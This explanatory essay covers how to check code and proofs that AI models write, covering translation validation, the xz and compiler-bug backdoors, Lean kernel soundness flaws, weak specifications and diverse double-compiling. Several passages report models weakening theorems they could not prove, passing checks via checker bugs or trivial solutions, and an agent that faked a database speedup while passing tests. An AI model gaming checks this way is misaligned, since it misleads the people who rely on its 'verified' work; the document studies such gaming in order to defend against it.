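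The remedy is to examine the original itself, by reading it or checking it against a specification. Wheeler makes a similar point about diverse double-compiling, a method for checking that a compiler's executable corresponds to its source. A compiler that passes may still be malicious, but people can then find out what it does by reading the source. Wheeler gives an example that the method would not typically detect, an update that made Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 quietly add telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. A compiler can add such calls and still match its source if the source includes the code that adds them.

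### Undefined behaviour in the original

Kim and colleagues, who built R2C2, define a program's behaviour as a set of traces. Each trace lists what the program exchanges with the outside world, in order, and ends with the value it returns. A translation T refines an original S if every trace of T is also a trace of S:

Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S)

If S reaches undefined behaviour, the definition allows every possible trace from that point on, so the condition holds whatever T does next, even if it is harmful.

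A validator sets no limits on what a translation does in runs that reach undefined behaviour. Suppose a C program overruns an array whenever a user's name is longer than 64 characters. The validator still checks what the translation does with shorter names, but the translation can do anything with longer ones.

Stated assumptions have the same effect. LLVM has an instruction that tells the optimiser to assume a condition, such as that a divisor is not zero. Liao and colleagues use it in Trivet to express when an optimisation is supposed to be valid. An input that breaks the condition counts as undefined behaviour in the original, so the proof for that input is trivial. Anyone relying on such a proof should also read its assumptions.

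Compilers have unintentionally opened security holes in this way. In 2009, a Linux network driver turned out to read data through a pointer before checking that the pointer was valid. An invalid read is undefined behaviour, so GCC could assume the pointer was valid and delete the later check as redundant. This made an ordinary bug exploitable. The Linux developers responded by switching on a GCC option that keeps such checks.

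One remedy is to prove that the original never reaches undefined behaviour, as the seL4 researchers had to do in their proof about the kernel's C code. Another is to define the behaviour, for example with the wrap-round rule in the earlier 8-bit example, so that the validator has something to compare. The compiler then loses some optimisations.

Translating the program into safe Rust only partly solves the problem. The Rust version's behavior is always defined, but where the C original's behavior is undefined, a validator cannot tell whether the Rust behavior is what the user wanted.

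### Timing and leftover data

A validator also doesn't check anything its definition of behaviour leaves out. In R2C2's definition, internal steps add nothing to a trace, so a program that takes ten steps to answer can have the same trace as one that takes ten million. CompCert's theorem also excludes running time and memory use. A translation could pass either check and still be too slow to use, or have a running time that depends on a secret key and so reveals something about the key.

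Correct compilers can also leave secrets behind in memory. A careful program overwrites a password after using it. If the program never reads that part of memory again, the overwrite has no effect on the output, so an optimiser may delete it. The result is a valid refinement, but the password remains in memory, where a bug might expose it.

In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues studied security bugs that compilers introduce while working as intended. They found that people often dispute who is at fault. Compiler developers expect programmers to know every assumption in the language's rules, and programmers may wrongly assume that secure source code stays secure after compilation.

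The published remedies add particular security properties to the rules. The 2023 C standard, for instance, added a memory-erasing function that compilers must not optimise away, and researchers have proved that a modified CompCert preserves a property that keeps secrets from influencing a program's timing. Each covers one known problem, so a user still has to think of a property before anyone can check it.

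### Build files and the xz backdoor

A program's source code usually comes with build files, which tell the computer what to compile and how to combine the results. A validator that compares functions does not examine these files, so it can miss malicious code that they add. The xz backdoor, which Andres Freund discovered in 2024, used a build script to add such code.

The xz compression library is part of most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for about two years and became one of its maintainers. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The build code that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download, so a library built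 directly from the repository would not have contained the backdoor.

Suppose a code model had translated the library's C functions into Rust and a validator had correctly approved every one. Its approval would not have covered the build files or the test data. Comparing the repository's source with the whole finished library could in principle have exposed the added code, but no validator described so far has done that for ordinary software of this kind.

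More practical remedies are to build from the repository or check that the release archive matches it. Reproducible builds, which give bit-for-bit identical output from the same source, help detect tampering on a single build machine. They would not have been enough here, because everyone who built from the malicious archive could have got the same malicious library. A coding agent that translates a whole project will probably write new build files too, so somebody has to review those separately.

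### Backdoors through compiler bugs

A compiler bug can turn source code that is harmless by the rules of its language into a harmful executable. In 2015, Scotty Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr demonstrated this with sudo, a Unix program that lets approved users run commands as an administrator. Regehr's *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors* explains that their C source contained no backdoor, but version 3.3 of Clang, an LLVM-based compiler, introduced one when compiling it. The researchers used an existing bug in Clang and did not tamper with the compiler.

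The Pwnie Awards, a set of prizes for security research, described the backdoor as able to survive manual code review and even formal verification. This is true of verification that checks only the source code, because the altered sudo source was harmless as C defines its behavior.

Validating the compilation closes this gap because it compares the source with what the compiler produced. An unapproved user gets special access in the executable but not in the source, so the case is a counterexample. Regehr lists translation validation among the defences and says it "would detect the miscompilation as it occurs".

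A validator can only catch a bug in a step it checks. R2C2 does not check the steps before or after LLVM's intermediate language. Users must also ship the translation that R2C2 checked, because rebuilding the same Rust code with another compiler version or different settings creates a new, unvalidated one.

Another defence is to run several versions of a program side by side and compare what they do. In *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor*, Cadar, Pina and Regehr (2015) used a system called Varan to do this with copies of sudo built with different compilers. This defeated the backdoor, assuming the bug did not affect all the compilers.

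Regehr also suggested looking for past cases. One could compile an entire Linux distribution with two compilers that differ only in one bug fix, then inspect every program that comes out differently. Isolating a single fix is often difficult, and many of the differences would be harmless. Regehr guessed in 2015 that most backdoors of this kind, if any exist, will never be detected.

### Conditions for accepting an AI-written proof

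When a model writes the proof as well as the translation, a user who distrusts the model has to consider how a bad proof might get through. Trivet accepts a model's proof that an optimisation is correct only if it meets four conditions:

1. Lean's kernel accepts the completed proof. Otherwise the user would have only the model's word that each step is valid.
2. The proof contains neither "sorry" nor "admit". These are placeholders for missing steps, and Lean will provisionally accept a theorem that contains one.
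3. The proof depends only on Lean's standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so a model that could add its own might simply assume what it was supposed to prove.
4. The definitions of the two programs and the statement of the theorem are unchanged. Otherwise the model could prove something easier, as models did while working on CertiCoq and CompCert4Lean.

Trivet's prompt also forbids the model to change the theorem, but Trivet checks that it hasn't, so the user does not have to rely on the model to obey. Trivet skips the third check for counterexamples because the model supplies only numbers, such as the inputs on which two functions differ, and an ordinary program builds the proof from them without adding axioms.

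In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one proof-search command report success without producing a theorem that had gone through the normal kernel check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write proofs, to this bug. It also recommends strict checking during training as well as in evaluation. That seems wise, because a model rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to produce whatever the checker accepts.

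A theorem in a large project can also be unfinished because it depends on an unproved result. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a long formal proof of a result from quantum computing. On 20 May 2026, one of the project's theorems came to depend on a smaller result that still contained "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, and the list of permitted axioms had been changed to allow this. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later. The fix supplied the missing proof and restored the list.

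The check on axioms also rules out native_decide, a shortcut that runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result. Using it adds Lean's entire compiler to the trusted computing base, and people have used compiler bugs to prove false statements with it. But the check does not catch an assumption written into the theorem itself ("if P is true, then the translation is correct"), because Lean does not count P as an axiom. Catching it requires comparing the theorem statement with a trusted copy. Rute (2025) argued on a Lean discussion forum that if a tool for this comparison wrongly approves a proof, developers should treat the failure as seriously as a kernel bug.

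### Flaws in proof checkers

The four conditions still depend on the kernel being right. A soundness bug is a kernel bug that lets somebody prove a false statement. One such bug is enough to make any statement provable, because in logic every statement follows from a falsehood. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) called these bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several in Lean within about two months.

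Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive. According to Lean's reference manual, it builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code should do no damage. It then exports the proof, replays it with the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the theorem matches the one in a file the user trusts. Independent kernels, such as nanoda (written in Rust) and lean4lean (written in Lean), check the same proofs with different code.

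The table lists the flaws described in Lean's release notes for 22 July (Lean, 2026), 28 July (Lean, 2026) and 14 September (Lean, 2026). The developers have fixed all of them.

| Fixed in 2026 | Who found it | Kind of flaw | What was unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Kernel flaw usable only by a program running alongside the kernel | comparator |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Missing check in the kernel | nanoda |
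| 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Answers that depended on earlier questions | nanoda, which rejected both known exploits |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | Incomplete check in the kernel | lean4lean, as far as its developers know |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | Memory error in the software that runs Lean | Kernels that do not use that software |

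A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger any of these flaws. The three from September all require deliberately constructed input, and Lean's developers say they matter for proofs from an untrusted source. A code model suspected of sabotage is such a source. There is no published case of a model using a kernel flaw to pass off a bad translation, but models have now found such flaws when asked.

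Other flaws lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. An error in a function that extracts part of a text caused this and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert and R2C2, has had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) records a flaw that could leave a safety check off when it should have come back on, letting Rocq accept logically inconsistent definitions. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes another flaw, where the command that lists a proof's assumptions could report none for a proof of a falsehood. Rocq's standalone checker rejects that proof, so users should run the checker as well as the built-in command.

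### Using a second kernel

A second kernel that shares no code with the first is a strong defence, because a false proof has to exploit a bug in each. But the July flaw showed that this defence can fail. On 25 July, Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

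Lean's developers explained why the official kernel and an old version of nanoda both accepted the proof in a postmortem that skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel skipped a check on one part of the proof. nanoda examined that part, but an unrelated bug let it through. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

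The developers concluded that independent kernels still work if users keep all of them up to date. The kernels also need to be independent in the part of the code that contains the flaw. lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from it. One of the September flaws was in both the official kernel and nanoda, so even separately written kernels can have the same flaw.

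comparator does not replace a second kernel. As Lean's developers note, some soundness bugs survive the export step and affect comparator too, unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that even a very large proof can be checked this thoroughly. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports that two tools compared the theorem with a separately written statement and that several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. One run of nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Proofs about translated programs are usually far smaller, so the effort of running a second kernel should rarely be a reason to skip it.

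### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Bugs in verified software have come more often from the ordinary code around the proof than from kernel flaws. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each lets several computers work together to store data or run a service, even if some of them fail.

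The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. In mature systems without proofs, they found that such bugs were common. But they did find 16 bugs elsewhere in the three systems:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| The shim layer, which is unproved code connecting the proved part to the network and files | 11 |
| The verification tools | 3 |
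| The specification | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece. Another bug let a client inject extra commands into the server. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could have led a tool to approve an incorrect program.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers warn against generalising too far, but the same sort of bug turned up in 2026. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, kirancodes tested a file-compression program verified in Lean and found two problems outside the proved part: a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to make the program's archive reader fail.

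Fonseca and colleagues' remedy was PK, a set of tools that tests the places where proved and unproved code meet. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. PK is designed to find accidental bugs and could miss a rare trigger. But the components at fault were typically only a few hundred lines of code, few enough for a person to read in full.

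## What can be checked when AI writes new code?

New code has no original to compare it with, so a user has to check it against a specification. If the program comes with a proof that it meets the specification, a machine can check the proof, and the user need not trust the model that wrote the program. But somebody has to write the specification, and a bad program can meet a carelessly written one. Models have become fairly good at writing the proofs but are much less reliable at writing the specifications.

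### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. For any two positions *i* and *j* in the output:

i < j ⇒ output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it is out of order, and a proof checker would be right to accept a proof that the function meets the requirement.

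The specification needs a condition that connects the output to the input. "Every number in the input must appear in the output" would rule out the empty list, but for the input [3, 1, 3] it would still allow [1, 3], which has lost one of the 3s. The condition therefore has to count. For every number *v*:

count(v, output) = count(v, input)

The number 3 occurs twice in [3, 1, 3] and never in an empty list, so the trick of returning an empty list now fails. The output [1, 3] also fails, because it contains 3 only once. Only [1, 3, 3] meets both conditions, and for any list of numbers there is exactly one output that does.

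### Weak and wrong specifications

The original sorting specification was too weak because some incorrect functions satisfy it, along with every correct one. A specification is wrong if it rules out a correct program. If the user had required each number to be strictly greater than the one before, a correct function would have failed the specification on [3, 1, 3], which sorts to [1, 3, 3].

Correct examples will expose a wrong specification, because it rejects some of them. A weak specification accepts them all, so to find the weakness, a tester has to try incorrect outputs and see whether the specification accepts any.

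Specifications that look sensible can be weak. Lorica (2026) explains in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that lean-zip, the compression program that kirancodes tested, has a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. That property is essential, but a program that simply returned its input unchanged would have it too. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet still passed every test.

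A specification can also make assumptions that nothing satisfies, and any conclusion follows from those. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A model had to write in Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

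### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 George Necula, who later built the validator for GCC, proposed a way to run code from a supplier one has no reason to trust. He called it proof-carrying code. In outline:

1. The receiver publishes a policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver works out, from the program that actually arrived, a formula that must be true if the program is to obey the policy.
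4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula, and the receiver then runs the program.

The supplier has to find the proof, which is hard, while checking it is much easier for the receiver. If somebody alters the program on the way, the formula normally changes too, and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

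Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the same reasoning to AI and would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. This assumes the proof checker is sound, so it is still worth checking the proof with a second kernel.

It also matters that the receiver chooses the policy. A supplier who could choose it would have no need to forge a proof.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean

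Several programming languages now let a model write a program along with the material for its proof. In Dafny, each function can have a *requires* clause for what the function may assume about its input and an *ensures* clause for what must be true of its output. An SMT solver then tries to prove that the code meets these conditions.

The solver often needs hints, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists loop invariants among them. A loop invariant is a statement that holds at the start of every repetition of a loop. In one simple sorting method, for example, the invariant might be that the first *k* items are in their final places after *k* repetitions. Most developers lack the knowledge of logic needed to write such hints, so Dafny's developers built a tool in which a model writes them. As with the hints a compiler gives a validator, a false invariant cannot get a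 faulty program accepted.

Verus does much the same for Rust. Lean requires less trust because its kernel checks the finished proof, whereas users of Dafny and Verus must trust the whole verifier and its solver. However, Dafny is easier for models to write.

### The vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in difficulty. In the paper, "vericoding" means having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications across the three languages. One task is to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. The result must be a valid list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. The model can choose the method.

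The researchers tested nine models from 2025. Each usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages after a failure.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The researchers emphasize the figures in the last column, but the middle column is more relevant to a user with one model. Most tasks asked for a single function, typically under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. On the 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

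These rates are probably out of date. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the program already exists and the model only has to complete the proof, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Opus 4.1 about a year later.

Bursuc and colleagues guarded against altered specifications and skipped proofs, as Trivet does, and then read a random sample of the successful solutions. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In Dafny, the models gave trivial solutions where a weak specification allowed them. These solutions did what the task asked, but a user who saw only "verified" would not have known they were trivial.

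### When the model writes the specification too

Most people who ask a model for a program describe it in ordinary language, so the model has to write the specification too. An honest model may misunderstand the request. A model may also weaken a statement it cannot prove, as one did while working on CertiCoq, and a subverted model could do so on purpose.

A program can be "verified" when very little about it has been checked. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool converts it to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 short programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 5.3% had any *ensures* clause, which states what the code must guarantee, and 1.9% had one that referred to a condition defined in a specification.

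For the other 94.7%, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but had no clause about the result to prove. The example in the method's prompt has no such clause either, so the model was not cheating by leaving it out. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the 1.9% figure understates the useful proofs, since a clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The 5.3% figure does not have this problem.

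They also built a system that requires the link between proof and specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. The most likely reason is that the specifications were weak or wrong, although errors in the tools or tests could have the same effect. On the harder set, 7.8% of 6,870 attempts succeeded from start to finish. The best previously published rate was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5 under different conditions.

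### A score for weak specifications

Usually nobody has a correct specification to compare with the one the model wrote. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) propose an "equivalence score" that doesn't need a reference specification. Dafny first does the usual check that the code meets the specification, then checks that the specification allows no output other than the code's.

Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, with a specification that requires only that the result be at least *a*. The code passes the ordinary check. For the reverse check, Dafny takes an arbitrary result that is at least *a* and tries to prove that it equals the function's output. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the specification allows 3, but the function returns 5, so the proof fails. The weak sorting specification would also fail, because it allows an empty list.

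The benchmark has 2,389 problems. GPT-5 did best on the newly composed ones, but it produced matching code and specification within four attempts in only 2.65% of cases. Even in those cases, it had often simplified the program so much that it no longer did what the user wanted. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76% of an older, easier benchmark and none of this one. Newer models probably do better, but the low rates that Vempaty and colleagues found with 2026 models suggest that the task is still hard.

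A pass shows that the code and the specification agree, but both could still describe the wrong program or allow a second password. The score also fails specifications that deliberately leave a choice open, such as "return any one of the shortest routes".

### Review, tests and a second derivation

Even experts make mistakes when checking whether a specification matches what somebody wanted. Earlier researchers had found that five of 50 expert-written Dafny examples lacked a correct specification. Zeng and colleagues ran their score on the same 50 and found nine more with ambiguous specifications or faulty code, including one that omitted the requirement that an array keep its length. They could repair only eight of the 14 flawed examples.

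Good tools make review easier. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people audited Claude's proof about a system called VEIL and found a mistake in the trusted definitions that had weakened a theorem, although Claude had also proved the stronger version. They found most of the issues only after building a tool to present the material to a reader, and they recommend building one early.

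Tests can check a specification as well as a program. A method called Post2Exe turns a specification's condition on the output into a small program and runs it on known right and wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a specification that is meant to describe the largest number in a list but requires only that the result be at least zero. It accepts 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], so a test with that wrong answer exposes the weakness. Tests find such a weakness only if someone chooses a wrong answer that the specification accepts.

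Another approach is to translate a formal specification back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original description. Zeng and colleagues did this with Grok 4, and Claude 4 Sonnet judged that about 83% of the translations matched. A user could read such a translation without knowing Dafny. But a model does the translating, and models are imperfect judges of specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, cite a study of Verus in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in model-written specifications.

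Code that copies an existing program can be checked more reliably, by comparing its behaviour with the original's. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write Lean copies of functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent then had to approve the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed. New code has no such reference, and a second model that writes its own version from the same ambiguous request may make the same mistake.

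### Larger programs

Models can now prove properties of much larger programs if the properties are simple. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with a company called Theorem.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Each of its tests already defines where the input enters a library and what counts as a failure. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the failures as crashes, memory-safety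 errors and failed assertions (checks that the programmer wrote into the code).

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for an executable with 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction. While trying to prove the code safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and prepared fixes.

This approach suits a user who distrusts the model. The specifications came from existing tests, so Claude had little opportunity to choose easy ones. The proofs are about the executables, so the user does not have to trust the compiler. However, they cover only the 239 tested entry points, and only in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most people run these libraries on other processors, with executables that the proofs do not cover.

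Most of this code was not new, but the same kind of specification would work for new code. It would catch a flaw like Heartbleed but not Thompson's login backdoor, since a program can accept a second password without crashing.

Richer properties can be checked at this scale, but they leave more room for error. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software in Ada/SPARK, another language with built-in proof tools. The software included an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The tools proved all 49,280 conditions they generated, and supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the code by hand. However, the code had several critical defects outside what the proofs covered.

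### Why "contains no backdoor" is not a specification

A user who fears sabotage has to specify who may do what, rather than just that the program contains no backdoor. Whether something is a backdoor depends on what the user intended and on whether somebody hid it deliberately, and neither can be determined from the program alone. The same code for remote access could be a feature in one product and a backdoor in another.

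The wording matters a great deal. A natural first attempt for a login program is:

correct password ⇒ access granted

Thompson's subverted login program satisfied this, because everyone's real password still worked. The condition that rules out his backdoor points the other way:

access granted ⇒ correct password

The second password is a counterexample to this condition, just as it is to refinement.

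Some security properties, such as memory safety, apply to many programs, so people can write them once and reuse them. Lean (2026) describes a similar effort at Google for "unsafe" Rust. Developers write the safety conditions in Lean, in comments beside the code. In a demonstration, a coding agent wrote unsafe Rust and proved that it met such conditions.

If a function only calculates a result, a specification can rule out a backdoor in that result. The two sorting conditions allow only one output for each input, so a function that meets them cannot return anything else. But a login program also reads files, writes records and communicates over a network. The condition on passwords would not stop it from sending every password it receives to a stranger. The user would need another condition that limits what the program may send and to whom.

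## How does diverse double-compiling work?

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests whether a compiler's executable corresponds to its source code. The user rebuilds the compiler from that source, starting with a different compiler, and compares the result bit for bit with the original executable. If the two are identical and a few assumptions hold, the executable does exactly what its source code specifies, so it cannot contain a hidden alteration like Thompson's. DDC requires no formal specification or language definition, so it works on ordinary, unverified compilers.

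Wheeler credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who described it in a few sentences online in 1998. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 conference paper, which covered only compilers built from their own source. His 2009 dissertation extended it to other compilers and added a formal proof.

### Compile twice, then compare

Suppose a company supplies version 5 of its C compiler, as source code and as an executable, and states that it built version 5 with version 4. Version 4 is the *parent* of version 5. A suspicious user could recompile version 5 with the company's copy of version 4, but this would prove little, because if that copy contained Thompson's alteration, it would put the alteration into version 5 again, and the user would get exactly the file the company supplied.

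The user instead obtains a *checking compiler* from somebody else and does the following:

1. Compile the source of version 4 with the checking compiler. The result, called stage 1, is a new executable of version 4.
2. Compile the source of version 5 with stage 1. The result, called stage 2, is a new executable of version 5.
3. Compare stage 2 with the company's executable of version 5, bit for bit.

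Wheeler writes sP for the parent's source, sA and cA for the source and executable of the compiler under test, and cT for the checking compiler. If compile(s, c) is the result of compiling source s with compiler c, then:

stage 1 = compile(sP, cT)

stage 2 = compile(sA, stage 1)

The compiler passes if stage 2 = cA.

Before releasing a new compiler, developers often use it to recompile its own source so that the released version benefits from its latest optimisations. In that case, the parent and the compiler under test have the same source, which the user compiles twice.

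Wheeler recommends repeating the company's own build before starting DDC. If the company's version 4 does not reproduce its version 5, the user is probably missing some detail of how the company built version 5, such as an option or a folder name. DDC would then fail for the same reason, and the user would learn nothing about tampering.

### Why different compilers give identical results

DDC does not require two compilers to produce the same executable from the same source. A common objection is that they never do, and for programs as large as a compiler that is almost always true. Stage 1 will almost certainly differ from the company's executable of version 4, but the two only have to behave in the same way.

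Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two working compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is an executable. So when stage 1 and the company's version 4 each compile the source of version 5, they should produce the same bytes.

DDC needs two compilations because the output of the first, stage 1, contains instructions chosen by the checking compiler. In the second compilation, that choice affects only how fast stage 1 runs, and the bytes stage 1 writes depend on the source of version 4.

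DDC works only if the parent, while compiling this particular source, keeps to behaviour that its language specifies. Wheeler's next example, a program that reads a whole number, adds 1 and prints the result, shows why. Both executables must print 6 when given 5, but they may print different results when given 2,147,483,648, because C only guarantees that this type of variable can hold 16-bit numbers.

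### An honest compiler and one with Thompson's alteration

The table shows how the test works on a compiler built from its own source, assuming that the source is clean. It covers both an executable that contains Thompson's alteration and one that doesn't.

| Step | Honest executable | Executable with Thompson's alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Recompile the source with the executable under test | Gives the same file again | Gives the same file again, including the alteration |
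| Compile the source with the checking compiler | Stage 1 is clean but has different bytes | Stage 1 is exactly the same as for the honest executable |
| Compile the source with stage 1 | Stage 2 is clean | Stage 2 is exactly the same as for the honest executable |
| Compare stage 2 with the executable under test | Identical | Different |

DDC uses the executable under test only in the final comparison. It does not run the executable in either compilation, so the executable cannot copy its alteration into the output. The checking compiler has no instructions for recognising the source of the compiler under test, so it translates that source like any other program.

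The mismatch appears in the final comparison, at the extra instructions that recognise the login program and the compiler. Comparing stage 1 with the executable under test would be useless, because they differ in both columns.

### The proof and its assumptions

Wheeler's main theorem is that a match implies correspondence:

stage 2 = cA ⇒ cA corresponds exactly to sA

Diverse double-compiling assumes that the checking compiler translates the parent's source correctly, and that the parent's source, when correctly translated, gives a compiler that translates sA correctly. Under these assumptions, stage 1 translates sA correctly, so stage 2 corresponds to sA. If cA is identical to stage 2, it corresponds to sA too.

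The checking compiler must therefore handle everything the parent's source uses, including any non-standard language extensions. It must also contain no trigger that affects this compilation. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must be free of such triggers too.

This theorem would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed the test, so Wheeler also proved that they pass under normal conditions. The company must have built the executable as it stated, from uncorrupted tools. The parent must also be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Some compilers use a random number to choose between two equally good optimisations, and the user has to fix that number before running the test. The checking compiler does not have to be deterministic, because the exact bytes of stage 1 do not matter.

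Only the theorem about honest compilers assumes determinism. A parent that behaves randomly can cause a false alarm but cannot make a corrupted executable pass. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one, so someone has to investigate. The cause might be a backdoor or a missing build option.

A program found the proofs, and a separate program checked every step. Wheeler used a third program to confirm that the assumptions do not contradict one another. The logic is therefore very unlikely to be wrong, but the proofs apply to a particular compiler on a particular machine only if the assumptions are true of them.

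### Why the checking compiler need not be wholly trustworthy

Wheeler calls the checking compiler "trusted" only in the sense that it must translate one program, the parent, correctly. It can be full of bugs, or even insert backdoors into other programs, as long as this doesn't affect the test's result.

If the checking compiler does tamper with the parent, the comparison will still fail unless its alteration leads to exactly the same bytes as the one in the executable under test. To pass DDC, an attacker therefore has to subvert both compilers in a coordinated way. The defender chooses the checking compiler, can do so after the attack, and can repeat the test with others. Wheeler suggests using a compiler that its owners never release, so that attackers cannot study it.

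Even if the checking compiler is reliable, people may not want to use it for everything because it is slow, produces slow programs or supports only part of the language. More importantly, relying on it alone would again give an attacker a single target, whereas DDC uses it to check another compiler.

Diversity makes a coordinated attack less likely. Ideally the two compilers share no code, come from different organisations and run on different operating systems and processors. An old compiler is a good choice, because its developers could hardly have planned to attack a compiler that did not yet exist. The user should check that the copy is also old, because an attacker could have tampered with it since the compiler's release.

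DDC needs less diversity than N-version programming does, because the compilers have to agree only on the source files in the test. Two compilers could still mistranslate those files in the same way by accident. Wheeler considers this rare for mature compilers, which developers routinely test on the compilers' own source. The chance of both accidentally producing the same working backdoor is negligible.

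### What a match leaves to the reader

As with translation validation, a match does not show that the source is clean, so the user still has to read it. If the parent's source is different, the user has to read that too, because a malicious parent could corrupt the compiler in both the company's build and the test, and the files would still match.

A match also doesn't show whether the compiler is correct. If the compiler's source contains a bug, an executable with the same bug should pass. The result applies only to the file tested. Wheeler recommends publishing a cryptographic hash of that file, a short fingerprint that others can compare with their own copy's, and repeating the test on each new release before anyone compiles with it.

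### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first applied DDC to tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the checking compiler. The files did not match. After much work, Wheeler traced the difference to two faults in tcc, neither of them malicious:

- tcc mishandled one kind of number conversion. As a result, a copy of tcc that had compiled itself sometimes chose a six-byte form of an instruction where a copy compiled with GCC chose an equivalent three-byte form.
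- tcc stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes and never set the last two, which ended up holding whatever the environment left there.

After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both faults, the files were identical. The comparison is evidently very sensitive, which makes alterations hard to hide but also means that a first attempt may well fail even when nothing has been subverted.

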